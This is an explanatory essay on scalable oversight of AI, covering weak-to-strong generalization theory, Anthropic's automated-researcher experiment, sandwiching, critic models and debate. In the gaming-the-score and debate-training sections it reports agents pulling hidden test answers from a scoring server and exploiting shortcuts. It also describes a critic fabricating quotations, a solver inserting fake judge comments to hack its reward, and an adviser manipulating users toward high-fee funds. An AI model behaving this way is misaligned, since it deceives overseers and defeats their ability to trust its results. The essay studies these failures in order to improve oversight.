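A small language model's mistakes are likely to differ from a person's. The model may misread a long sentence that an adult could easily follow, while a person may be swayed by flattery or a confident tone. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) points out that errors from language models and hurried people both tend to be systematic, but the two kinds may not be equally easy for a student model to learn. Since students can end up with very different accuracy from equally inaccurate labels, we can't assume that a PGR measured with a small model would be the same for a person who makes as many mistakes.

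People also have advantages that the experiment leaves out. An overseer can look things up, admit that she doesn't know, or ask another AI system to criticize an answer before she judges it. Ansh Radhakrishnan observes that a GPT-2-level model is far too weak to use such help. The experiment may therefore underestimate human overseers who have good support, although the two differences that Burns and colleagues describe make it overestimate those who work unaided.

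The supervisor and student in the original experiment differed mainly in size. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its own tests and warns that future systems may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan. A supervisor and student from the same family may have learned similar concepts, which could make the supervisor's intent easier for the student to learn.

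Burns and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning with the student as the reward model, which they listed as a question for later work. A student that recovers 80% of the gap still makes some of its supervisor's errors and some of its own, and a model trained against it could learn to exploit them, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The student also had no goals that the training might change, so it had no reason to resist by appearing to learn the task while holding something back. Burns and colleagues stated this as an assumption of their wider plan, in which a pretrained model would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals.

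Radhakrishnan suggests evaluating each method twice, once assuming the student is cooperative and once assuming it is scheming. In the second test, one team would build students that deliberately undermine the method, and the method's designers would have to make it work anyway. He thinks this test would be too harsh on methods that look inside the network, because the attacking team could shape a model's internal activity in ways a real schemer probably couldn't. But he doesn't see how else to become confident that weak-to-strong training would work on a scheming system, though he doesn't consider the problem fatal. One commenter expects every weak-to-strong training method to fail such a test, but expects some methods that strengthen the overseer to pass.

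Despite these limits, the experiment shows that a student can outperform its supervisor, and that simple changes to training can greatly affect by how much. A person who makes mistakes could therefore train a system that makes fewer. The results don't establish how many fewer, since PGR ranged from about zero to nearly one depending on the task, the method and how easy the supervisor was to copy.

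The overseer also couldn't compute PGR herself. Measuring the student's score and the ceiling requires correct answers, and if she had those, she could have trained the student on them. Even the weak supervisors learned their tasks from correct answers, which nobody could supply for questions beyond everyone's ability. EleutherAI notes that someone still has to verify that a model has generalized in the desired way, using a more reliable signal than the judgments that trained it.

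The setup could come closer to the real problem if people provided the labels. In 2023 the researchers suggested using third-grade children to supervise the strongest models, and in the 2024 version they suggested adults working outside their expertise. The student would then learn from human mistakes instead of a small model's, and its supervisor would be one it had learned to predict during pretraining. Experts would still need to know the answers, so this would not cover questions that no person can judge.

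## When a student learns more than its supervisor knows

How far a student can improve on its supervisor depends on where the supervisor's mistakes fall as well as how many there are. In an invented example, a supervisor labels 25 very similar cases that all have the same right answer, and each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. The probability that most of the labels are right is

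$$\sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.3^k \, 0.7^{25-k} \approx 0.98$$

A student that treats the 25 cases alike must give them all the same answer, and the majority's answer matches the most labels. The student will therefore be right about 98% of the time, although its supervisor is right only 70%.

If the supervisor is wrong about the whole group, the student learns the error and can end up less accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels half of all groups perfectly, but each label in the other half has a 60% chance of being wrong. The overall error rate is still 30%. But in the bad groups, the majority label is right only about 15% of the time, so the student is right on about 58% of all cases, compared with the supervisor's 70%.

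Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, showed how much random error in training labels image classifiers of that period could tolerate. For every correctly labeled picture of a handwritten digit, they added 100 with random labels. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, barely better than guessing among ten digits, but the best network still recognized over 90% of new digits. Training also worked when the errors favored particular wrong digits, as long as the right digit remained the most common label. More noise required more data. With ten random labels for each correct one, 2,000 correct labels were enough to reach 90% accuracy, but with fifty it took 10,000.

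In those experiments, a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular picture, whereas an overseer's systematic errors depend on the case.

### Correcting labels and filling in blanks

A trained model normally gives the same case the same label every time, so its labels contain no random noise to average out. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore looked for an explanation that doesn't need such noise. They call a possibly wrong label a pseudolabel and distinguish two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student makes fewer mistakes than the supervisor on cases the supervisor labeled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on cases the supervisor didn't label.

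Their example uses film reviews. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, mistakes included. The mistakes are harder to copy for a student that represents the meaning of a review. If the rule labels a glowing review negative because it contains "horrible", paraphrases without that word still look positive to the student. To copy the mistake, it would have to treat reviews that mean nearly the same thing differently.

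The theory calls such paraphrases neighbors. Its main condition, expansion, is that correctly labeled cases have many wrongly labeled neighbors. A number c measures this. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large group containing half of the correctly labeled cases has at least 40% of the wrongly labeled ones as neighbors. Among cases with the same right answer, and under some further technical conditions, the student's true error rate then satisfies

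$$E_{\text{true}} \le E_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\,\rho$$

Here $E_{\text{weak}}$ is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels, α is the supervisor's error rate (which must be below one half), and ρ is the share of cases where the student gives a different answer to some neighbor.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, and the student disagrees with 15% of the supervisor's labels but always gives neighbors the same label. With c = 0.8, the student's error rate is at most 15% + 20% × (1 − 1.2) = 11%. With c = 0.4, the limit rises to 23%, which is above the supervisor's 20%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

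Coverage expansion requires a similar connection between the blank cases and both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones. For a student that always treats neighbors alike, the bound in its simplest form is

$$E_{\text{blank}} \le \frac{E_{\text{weak}} - c\,\alpha}{c\,(1 - 2\alpha)}$$

If the connection is perfect (c = 1), the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, and the student disagrees with 26% of the labels, then the student gets at most 10% of the blank cases wrong.

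Results can vary widely even with one supervisor and one student, as they did between negative and positive film reviews. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student got at most 4% of them wrong across five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule's error rate was 33% and the student's reached 35%. Measured expansion was about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. On reviews the rule left unlabeled, the student was wrong at most 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

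An overseer who is short of time could plausibly meet the expansion condition. She may miss a flaw in one program but catch it in similar ones, and a student that recognizes the similarity can learn from the cases she got right. An overseer who lacks the skill to recognize the flaw will miss it in the similar programs too, leaving few correct labels nearby to learn from. Lang and colleagues showed that researchers can estimate expansion from a finite sample, but only if they know which labels are right.

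### What a student gains by disagreeing

Training pushes a student to agree with its supervisor, but a student that agrees completely has learned nothing more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this exact for predictions of a number, such as a price:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

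All three terms are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the student differs from the supervisor by 9, the student's error is at most 16.

The proof is geometric and represents every possible set of predictions as a point, with similar predictions close together. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, and so is any average of two reachable points, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

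Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore not in itself a sign of quality. A student that answered at random would disagree often, but it would not have matched its supervisor as closely as it could. The guarantee applies when the student has achieved that closest match and the remaining disagreement consists of the supervisor's mistakes that it could not reproduce.

In experiments on artificial and real data, the student's gain over its supervisor closely matched the disagreement between them. The assumption about averages holds when developers train only the last layer of a network, but it generally fails when they retrain the whole network. The basic result also assumes that the student can express the truth exactly, though a second version allows small deviations. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to tasks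 that sort cases into categories, using an unusual training method that averages several final layers.

Human overseers are a difficult case for this theory. If a system can represent both the truth and its overseer's mistakes, it could learn to simulate the overseer. Training could then bring its answers arbitrarily close to the overseer's, and the guaranteed gain would shrink to zero.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put limits on the student in both directions. They measured error and disagreement by the KL divergence between predicted probabilities, and found that

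$$E_{\text{supervisor}} - C\sqrt{d} \;\le\; E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; E_{\text{supervisor}} + C\sqrt{d}$$

where d is the disagreement and C is a positive constant. The student can't be much better than its supervisor unless d is large, but plain training works to make d small. Pushing the training further therefore limits both the possible improvement and the possible harm.

They proved a similar result for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For yes-or-no questions, the calibration errors of student and supervisor can differ by at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$. With d = 0.01, this is about 10 percentage points, so if the supervisor's confidence is off by 20 points on average, the student's will be off by at least 10.

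These bounds need much weaker assumptions than the earlier guarantees, but they also guarantee less, since the student can be worse than its supervisor. They require each possible answer to have a probability above zero, so a human overseer would have to say how confident she is instead of just answering yes or no. Yao and colleagues tested small, older models (GPT-2 and Pythia) on judging which of two replies was less harmful. Better supervisors produced better students, but larger students tended to be less well calibrated.

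Most of these explanations assume the student has an advantage over the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three: the student can represent more, its training discourages complicated patterns more strongly, or it stops training before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. A human overseer has no control over the first, but developers choose the other two. The paper questions whether the student needs any such advantage.

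### When the overseer's errors run together

People's mistakes are often far from independent. Recchia and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed earlier work in which people appeared to benefit from a simple way of working with an AI system. They suggest that participants often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. If an overseer labels data this way, her labels on the hardest cases repeat the model's answers. Training on those labels can't correct the model, and the share of such cases grows as the model becomes more capable than she is.

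A student may also become very confident in cases that its supervisor cannot judge. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that average accuracy can hide this failure, so they examined how confidence and uncertainty vary across examples. They tested four ways of training a strong model, including reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback, on two sets of safety preferences.

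Many of an overseer's errors may come from relying on something that usually accompanies the right answer, such as a long explanation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes these errors mathematically, separately from random label noise. In its model, a student inherits less of its supervisor's error if the two represent the relevant features differently. An AI system that represents a problem very differently from its overseer might therefore inherit fewer of her mistakes, unless it also learns to predict her judgments.

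The overseer could instead work out which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* treats this as the key problem in selecting training data, and warns that wrong labels given with high confidence can do far more damage when the student faces cases unlike those its supervisor learned from. But confidence is a useful guide to which labels to trust only if the overseer is less confident when she is wrong.

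### What unlabeled cases can't reveal

Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that an overseer without correct answers sometimes cannot tell from a student's behavior whether training helped, even with unlimited unlabeled cases and unlimited training. Their reason is that a student inherits only the errors it can represent, and the overseer can't observe which part of a label is error.

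A small example from their proof shows how this happens. Each case has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. Whether dropping v was an improvement depends on the truth:

| True answer | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
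|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student has discarded correct information if the truth is ½u + v, and a mistake if the truth is the exact opposite. The supervisor's labels, the student and all the unlabeled cases are identical in both situations, so no method without access to correct answers can reliably distinguish them. In the situation where it performs worse, any such method will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helped.

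Adding supervisors doesn't solve this, because comparing them shows how their errors differ but not which errors they share. Picking the most accurate supervisor can also be a bad choice, because a less accurate one may make mistakes that the student can't represent and so won't learn.

Encouragingly, a limited number of correct labels can settle the question. The number needed depends on how much uncertainty remains after comparing the supervisors and students, not directly on how many features the student can represent. Li and Cai assume squared error and a student whose predictions change in proportion to its labels. Training only a final layer can meet the second assumption, but retraining a whole language model does not, so the exact numbers don't carry over. Making the student more complicated seems unlikely to remove the basic ambiguity.

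The overseer may be unable to supply correct labels for the work that matters most. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in open-ended research, human judgment is systematically flawed and training will concentrate an agent's mistakes in the kinds reviewers are least likely to catch. Checking more of the same work would then still give a misleading estimate of how well training went.

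### Nine agents search for a method

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels. Wen and colleagues chose this problem partly because a single number, performance gap recovered (PGR), measures success. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The gap between them was wide, and each training run took less than two hours.

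The researchers prepared three tasks with yes-or-no or A-or-B answers:

- **Chat:** which of two replies is better?
- **Mathematics:** is this solution correct?
- **Code:** does this program solve the problem?

Each task had separate training and test questions, and some test questions came from a different source or were harder. For the code task, the researchers balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so a model could not score well just by detecting which problems were hard.

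Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. The methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing labels from the strong model itself, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own computing environment, and the agents shared their findings on a forum and could download each other's code. They could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

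The comparison with the researchers is somewhat uneven, because they were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and spent far more total hours searching. But the cost was modest, and the agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction, such as studying the model's internal activity or changing the weight of training examples. Without assigned directions, most agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their PGR was then almost three times the human result, but well below the 0.97 reached with assigned directions. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps also made the agents less effective, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to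 a full experiment.

### One method, step by step

The technical report explains five of the discovered methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One that reached 0.78 treats the supervisor as a witness of varying reliability:

1. The strong model, before any training on the task, compares replies A and B several times, with different wordings and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability that A is better.
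2. For each pair, the method records how confident the supervisor is, how strongly the strong model prefers one reply, how much its preference changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses these features to estimate how often the supervisor makes each kind of mistake. It has no correct answers, so it chooses the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the strong model's opinions.
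4. It combines the starting probability with the supervisor's label using Bayes' rule, then softens the result where it is uncertain.
5. It trains the student on these new probabilities, replaces the strong model's original opinions with the student's, and estimates the error rates again. It does this twice.

In an invented case, the strong model gives a 70% chance that A is better, but the supervisor picks B. The method estimates that for pairs like this, the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is better. Then

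$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.54$$

The student therefore trains on a label close to 50/50 instead of a firm "B". If the supervisor were equally likely to pick B whichever reply was better, its label would carry no information and the probability would stay at 0.7.

This works well when the two models make different mistakes. If both prefer A because it sounds more confident, the method still counts their preferences as independent evidence. With the same strengths of evidence, its estimated probability that A is better rises from 70% to about 82%, even if B is the better reply.

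### Transfer to new tasks and a production model

To test whether the methods worked beyond the chat data, the researchers applied two of the best to mathematics and code, allowing changes only to the settings. The most successful method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, and those were much less accurate for code.

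Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a set of human preferences about helpfulness. Performance on new questions improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues say this was the method with a PGR of 0.78 described above. Anthropic's shorter summary instead calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has reported a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

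The trial failed because the large model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the invented case above, if the starting probability had been 50% instead of 70%, A would have had only a one-in-three chance, and the student would mostly have followed the supervisor. The researchers only had the model choose A or B immediately, and they think letting it reason first might have worked better. One trial can't rule that out, but it shows that a high PGR on small models is weak evidence about a method's value for a large one.

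### Gaming the score

The agents also raised PGR in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student rely on it. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had probably written them and used each group's success rate. Some recovered hidden test answers from the scoring server. Others trained from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.

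The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

Selecting lucky runs is hard to separate from honest research. Suppose, for illustration, that a method's PGR varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 100 runs will then score about 0.1 above the average, even though the method hasn't improved. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, because scoring was unlimited, their chat test questions were in effect used to choose methods. The result of 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the leading method's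 gains are real, because the agents developed it on a different task.

Some shortcuts for mathematics and code also worked on the harder test questions, because those had the same exploitable patterns. Since changing the test questions would not always have exposed a shortcut, Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

For now, people can understand the agents' methods, and the researchers report that checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if training rewards agents only for results. An agent could then find a method that raises the score for reasons nobody can follow, and the overseer would have to judge from the score alone whether the method was a discovery or another trick.

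### A search that needed the answers

The student was trained only on the supervisor's labels, but the search for a training method also used the correct answers. Each time an agent submitted predictions, the server compared them with those answers and reported whether the agent was getting closer. The agents needed this feedback to know which of their many ideas to keep, but in a real oversight gap the correct answers would not be available.

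Developers could instead find a method on tasks they can check and then use it on tasks they can't. Anthropic hopes to do this by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents that can judge vaguer research questions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since given agents other problems that public benchmarks can score. But the results of transferring the methods from April ranged from almost complete recovery on mathematics to harm on code, and the researchers needed correct answers to tell whether a method had helped or harmed. On a task that nobody can check, developers might be unable to tell a method that had made the student worse from one that had worked.

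## Giving the human overseer help from AI

Besides hoping that a model will surpass its supervisor, developers can make the supervisor more capable. An overseer might use one AI system to look for flaws in another's work, or have two systems debate it. She then has to decide how much to trust help from systems with information she lacks.

### Sandwiching

To measure whether AI help works, researchers need questions that the overseer can't answer alone but that somebody can. Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching provides them by using a model that is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than a group of experts. The supervisors can't consult the experts or their writing, and the experts check the model's work only once the supervisors are satisfied with it. If the work is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed at the first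 attempt, because people could then use it where no experts exist.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams at levels from high school to professional, and participants lacked some of the knowledge needed to answer them. Other questions came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five.

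| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best setting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimate) | 90% | 94% |

The MMLU expert figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had time to read the story. Measured against these figures, the assistant closed about 55% of the gap on MMLU, where people lacked knowledge, and 63% on QuALITY, where they lacked time.

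This doesn't show that the participants could judge the model's answers. Suppose someone knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest. With four options per question, she scores about 57%, as the participants did alone. Now suppose she accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model, without special prompting, is right on 57% of those questions. Her score becomes

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

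which matches the observed result, although she never evaluated anything. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people in experiments like this often work in just this way. The arithmetic is probably a little generous, since the model is likely to do worse on questions that people find hard. The participants' notes also describe real cross-examination. They asked about each option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

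Help also made people more confident, sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than accuracy did. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, better than the model's best). Keeping them would have violated the premise that participants need the model, but removing them made it harder to observe cases where the model's help doesn't improve performance. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but an overseer facing a real oversight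 gap would not get this feedback.

### Critics that point out flaws

A more focused kind of help is critique, in which a model lists the flaws in a piece of work. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2022, and in 2024 the company's CriticGPT did it for code. The method assumes that an overseer can recognize a flaw once the model points it out, even if she would never have found it herself. This is often true of software, where the model can name an input that crashes the program and the overseer can try it.

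In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an AI critic that monitors another AI's behavior. Their 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of them, the adviser had a secret goal, such as steering the participant to a fund with high broker fees. For about half of the participants, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned them when it noticed manipulation. It couldn't block anything or see the adviser's hidden reasoning.

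The manipulative adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older, weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging because an overseer may have to rely on a critic that is less capable than the system it criticizes. But the adviser never saw the warnings, so it couldn't answer them, and nobody had trained it to get past a warden.

But the warden also raised false alarms, so when the adviser was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden tended to flag ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt at steering.

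Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Let m be the share of conversations with a manipulative adviser, and suppose that every wrong decision costs the same. The warden then prevents more harm than it causes if

$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1 - m)$$

which requires m to be above about 20%. If being manipulated costs ten times as much as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to 2.4%. The true cost of false alarms may be lower than 8.6 points suggests. In the file-access task, participants who refused an honest request usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading only the files the adviser needed.

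Training a critic makes false criticism a bigger problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one Gemini model learned both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. The critic's reward rose with how often the judge rejected the solution.

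Early in training, the critic often agreed that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to accept long critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

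An obvious remedy is to reward the critic for being right, but that requires correct answers. The researchers had them, so they tested two versions of this reward. A model rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The critic could evidently learn to recognize a wrong solution, but it had much more trouble convincing a weaker judge that it was wrong.

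### Splitting a judgment into parts

If a judgment is too hard for an overseer, she may still manage it in pieces. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed doing this through iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer those, and combines the results. Developers train the next model to give the combined answer directly, and that model can then help with harder questions. The same year, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a similar method, recursive reward modeling, in which people first train assistants on easier evaluation tasks and then use those assistants to evaluate harder work.

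For a pension reform, one AI helper might check the forecast of life expectancy, another the assumed investment returns and a third the legal text. The overseer would read three short reports instead of a thousand pages. This works only if she can judge each part and if those judgments together are enough to judge the whole reform.

Bowman and colleagues' experiment gives some informal support for the first assumption. Participants found it useful to ask the assistant for separate facts and definitions before asking for the answer. They learned to trust it on single facts and distrust its long chains of reasoning. One wrote that starting with facts "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

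The second assumption fails when a flaw lies in how the parts fit together. The life-expectancy forecast and the investment forecast may each be reasonable, but one may assume a booming economy and the other a recession. A helper who sees only one forecast can't notice the conflict. OpenAI researchers had a similar problem in 2021 when they had a model summarize whole books by summarizing passages and then summarizing the summaries. A detail in the second chapter may matter only because of what happens in the last, and whoever summarizes the second chapter doesn't know that.

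Small errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts and the overseer has an independent 95% chance of judging each one correctly, she has only a 36% chance of judging them all correctly.

There is little recent evidence that splitting work up helps a judge during training. Kenton and colleagues asked their solver to present solutions in short numbered steps, hoping to make errors easier to spot. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the format distracted the model from the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so the result is weak evidence against judging the parts separately.

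### Experts who can only say no

Researchers can divide the possible answers among experts instead of dividing the question into parts. Suppose an AI system has to choose among four diagnoses, each from a different specialty, and no doctor knows all four specialties. A cardiologist may not be able to say what the patient has, but she can rule out heart disease.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure accuracy from such answers. For each question, they pick one of the K options at random and ask the expert in that field whether it is correct. If she says yes, they have the right answer. If she says no, they have ruled out one wrong option. Let q be the share of ruled-out cases in which the AI system chose something other than the ruled-out option. Its accuracy A is then

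$$A = (K - 1)\,q - (K - 2)$$

With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the expert ruled out. So a system that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the ruled-out option 10% of the time. That makes q = 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which is the system's actual accuracy.

A "no" is less informative than the right answer, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of one ordinary label takes

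$$1 + \frac{K - 2}{A}$$

labels that only rule something out, or about 3.9 in this example. Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial questions. They also used it to choose between designs for an AI agent, and the agent improved without anyone supplying full answers.

This is a rare case in which people who can't judge an answer can still reliably measure how often a system is right. It depends on strong conditions. The right answer has to be on the list, and every option must fall within somebody's expertise. The choice must also be random, because if experts ruled out only the silliest options, the system would avoid nearly all of them and look more accurate than it is. Mistakes also affect the estimate more than usual, since with four options an error of one point in q changes it by three points. The method estimates only average accuracy,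 so a doctor can't use it to tell whether today's diagnosis is wrong.

Most open-ended work doesn't come with a list of options. Experts could still reject a pension reform for reasons within their own fields, but if none of them did, the reform might still have a flaw in a field that nobody covers.

### Two models argue before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes training two equally capable models to win debates against each other. The models defend different answers and attack each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. The judge only has to understand the points on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not the whole subject. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

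Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments done before 2025, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about the QuALITY stories did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, also with hidden stories, found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, according to Recchia and colleagues, because judges agreed with them more often. Another 2024 study found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge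 answer alone.

Hiding the story from the judge makes the debaters better informed, but it mostly imitates an overseer who hasn't had time to read. An overseer who has read everything but not understood it needs an explanation rather than a quotation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

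Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Before the debate, participants chose between two statements, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

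The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because debate moved people from somewhat below the 50% that guessing would score to somewhat above it. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and ended only nine points above it. More encouragingly, people who felt very sure after the debate were right about 75% of the time. When the researchers combined the votes of several judges, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

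AI judges gave less consistent results on the same debates:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the honest debater had few wrong answers to correct and the dishonest one had many right answers to overturn. The contrast in the paper's title between people and weaker AI models therefore partly reflects how many questions each could already answer.

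People hold strong opinions on many of the questions they most need to judge. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after debate. AI judges told to adopt human backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

### Debate during training

All those experiments tested debate as an aid to judgment, but its original purpose was to supply a training signal. The best evidence on that use comes from Kenton and colleagues. For comparison with debate, they trained a solver on the weak judge's verdict alone. The solver learned to write comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

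With a critic limited to about 100 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver didn't learn these tricks. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training on correct answers.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for part of the loss.

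In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the results may differ because the problems in that study were easier, and its model could mostly solve them from the start. They still think judge hacking is likely in debate training unless developers restrict the debaters, and they needed some trial and error to find restrictions that worked. Their judge was an AI model, and their problems had definite answers. Neither study settles whether a human judge would be as reliable on work where nobody knows the answer.

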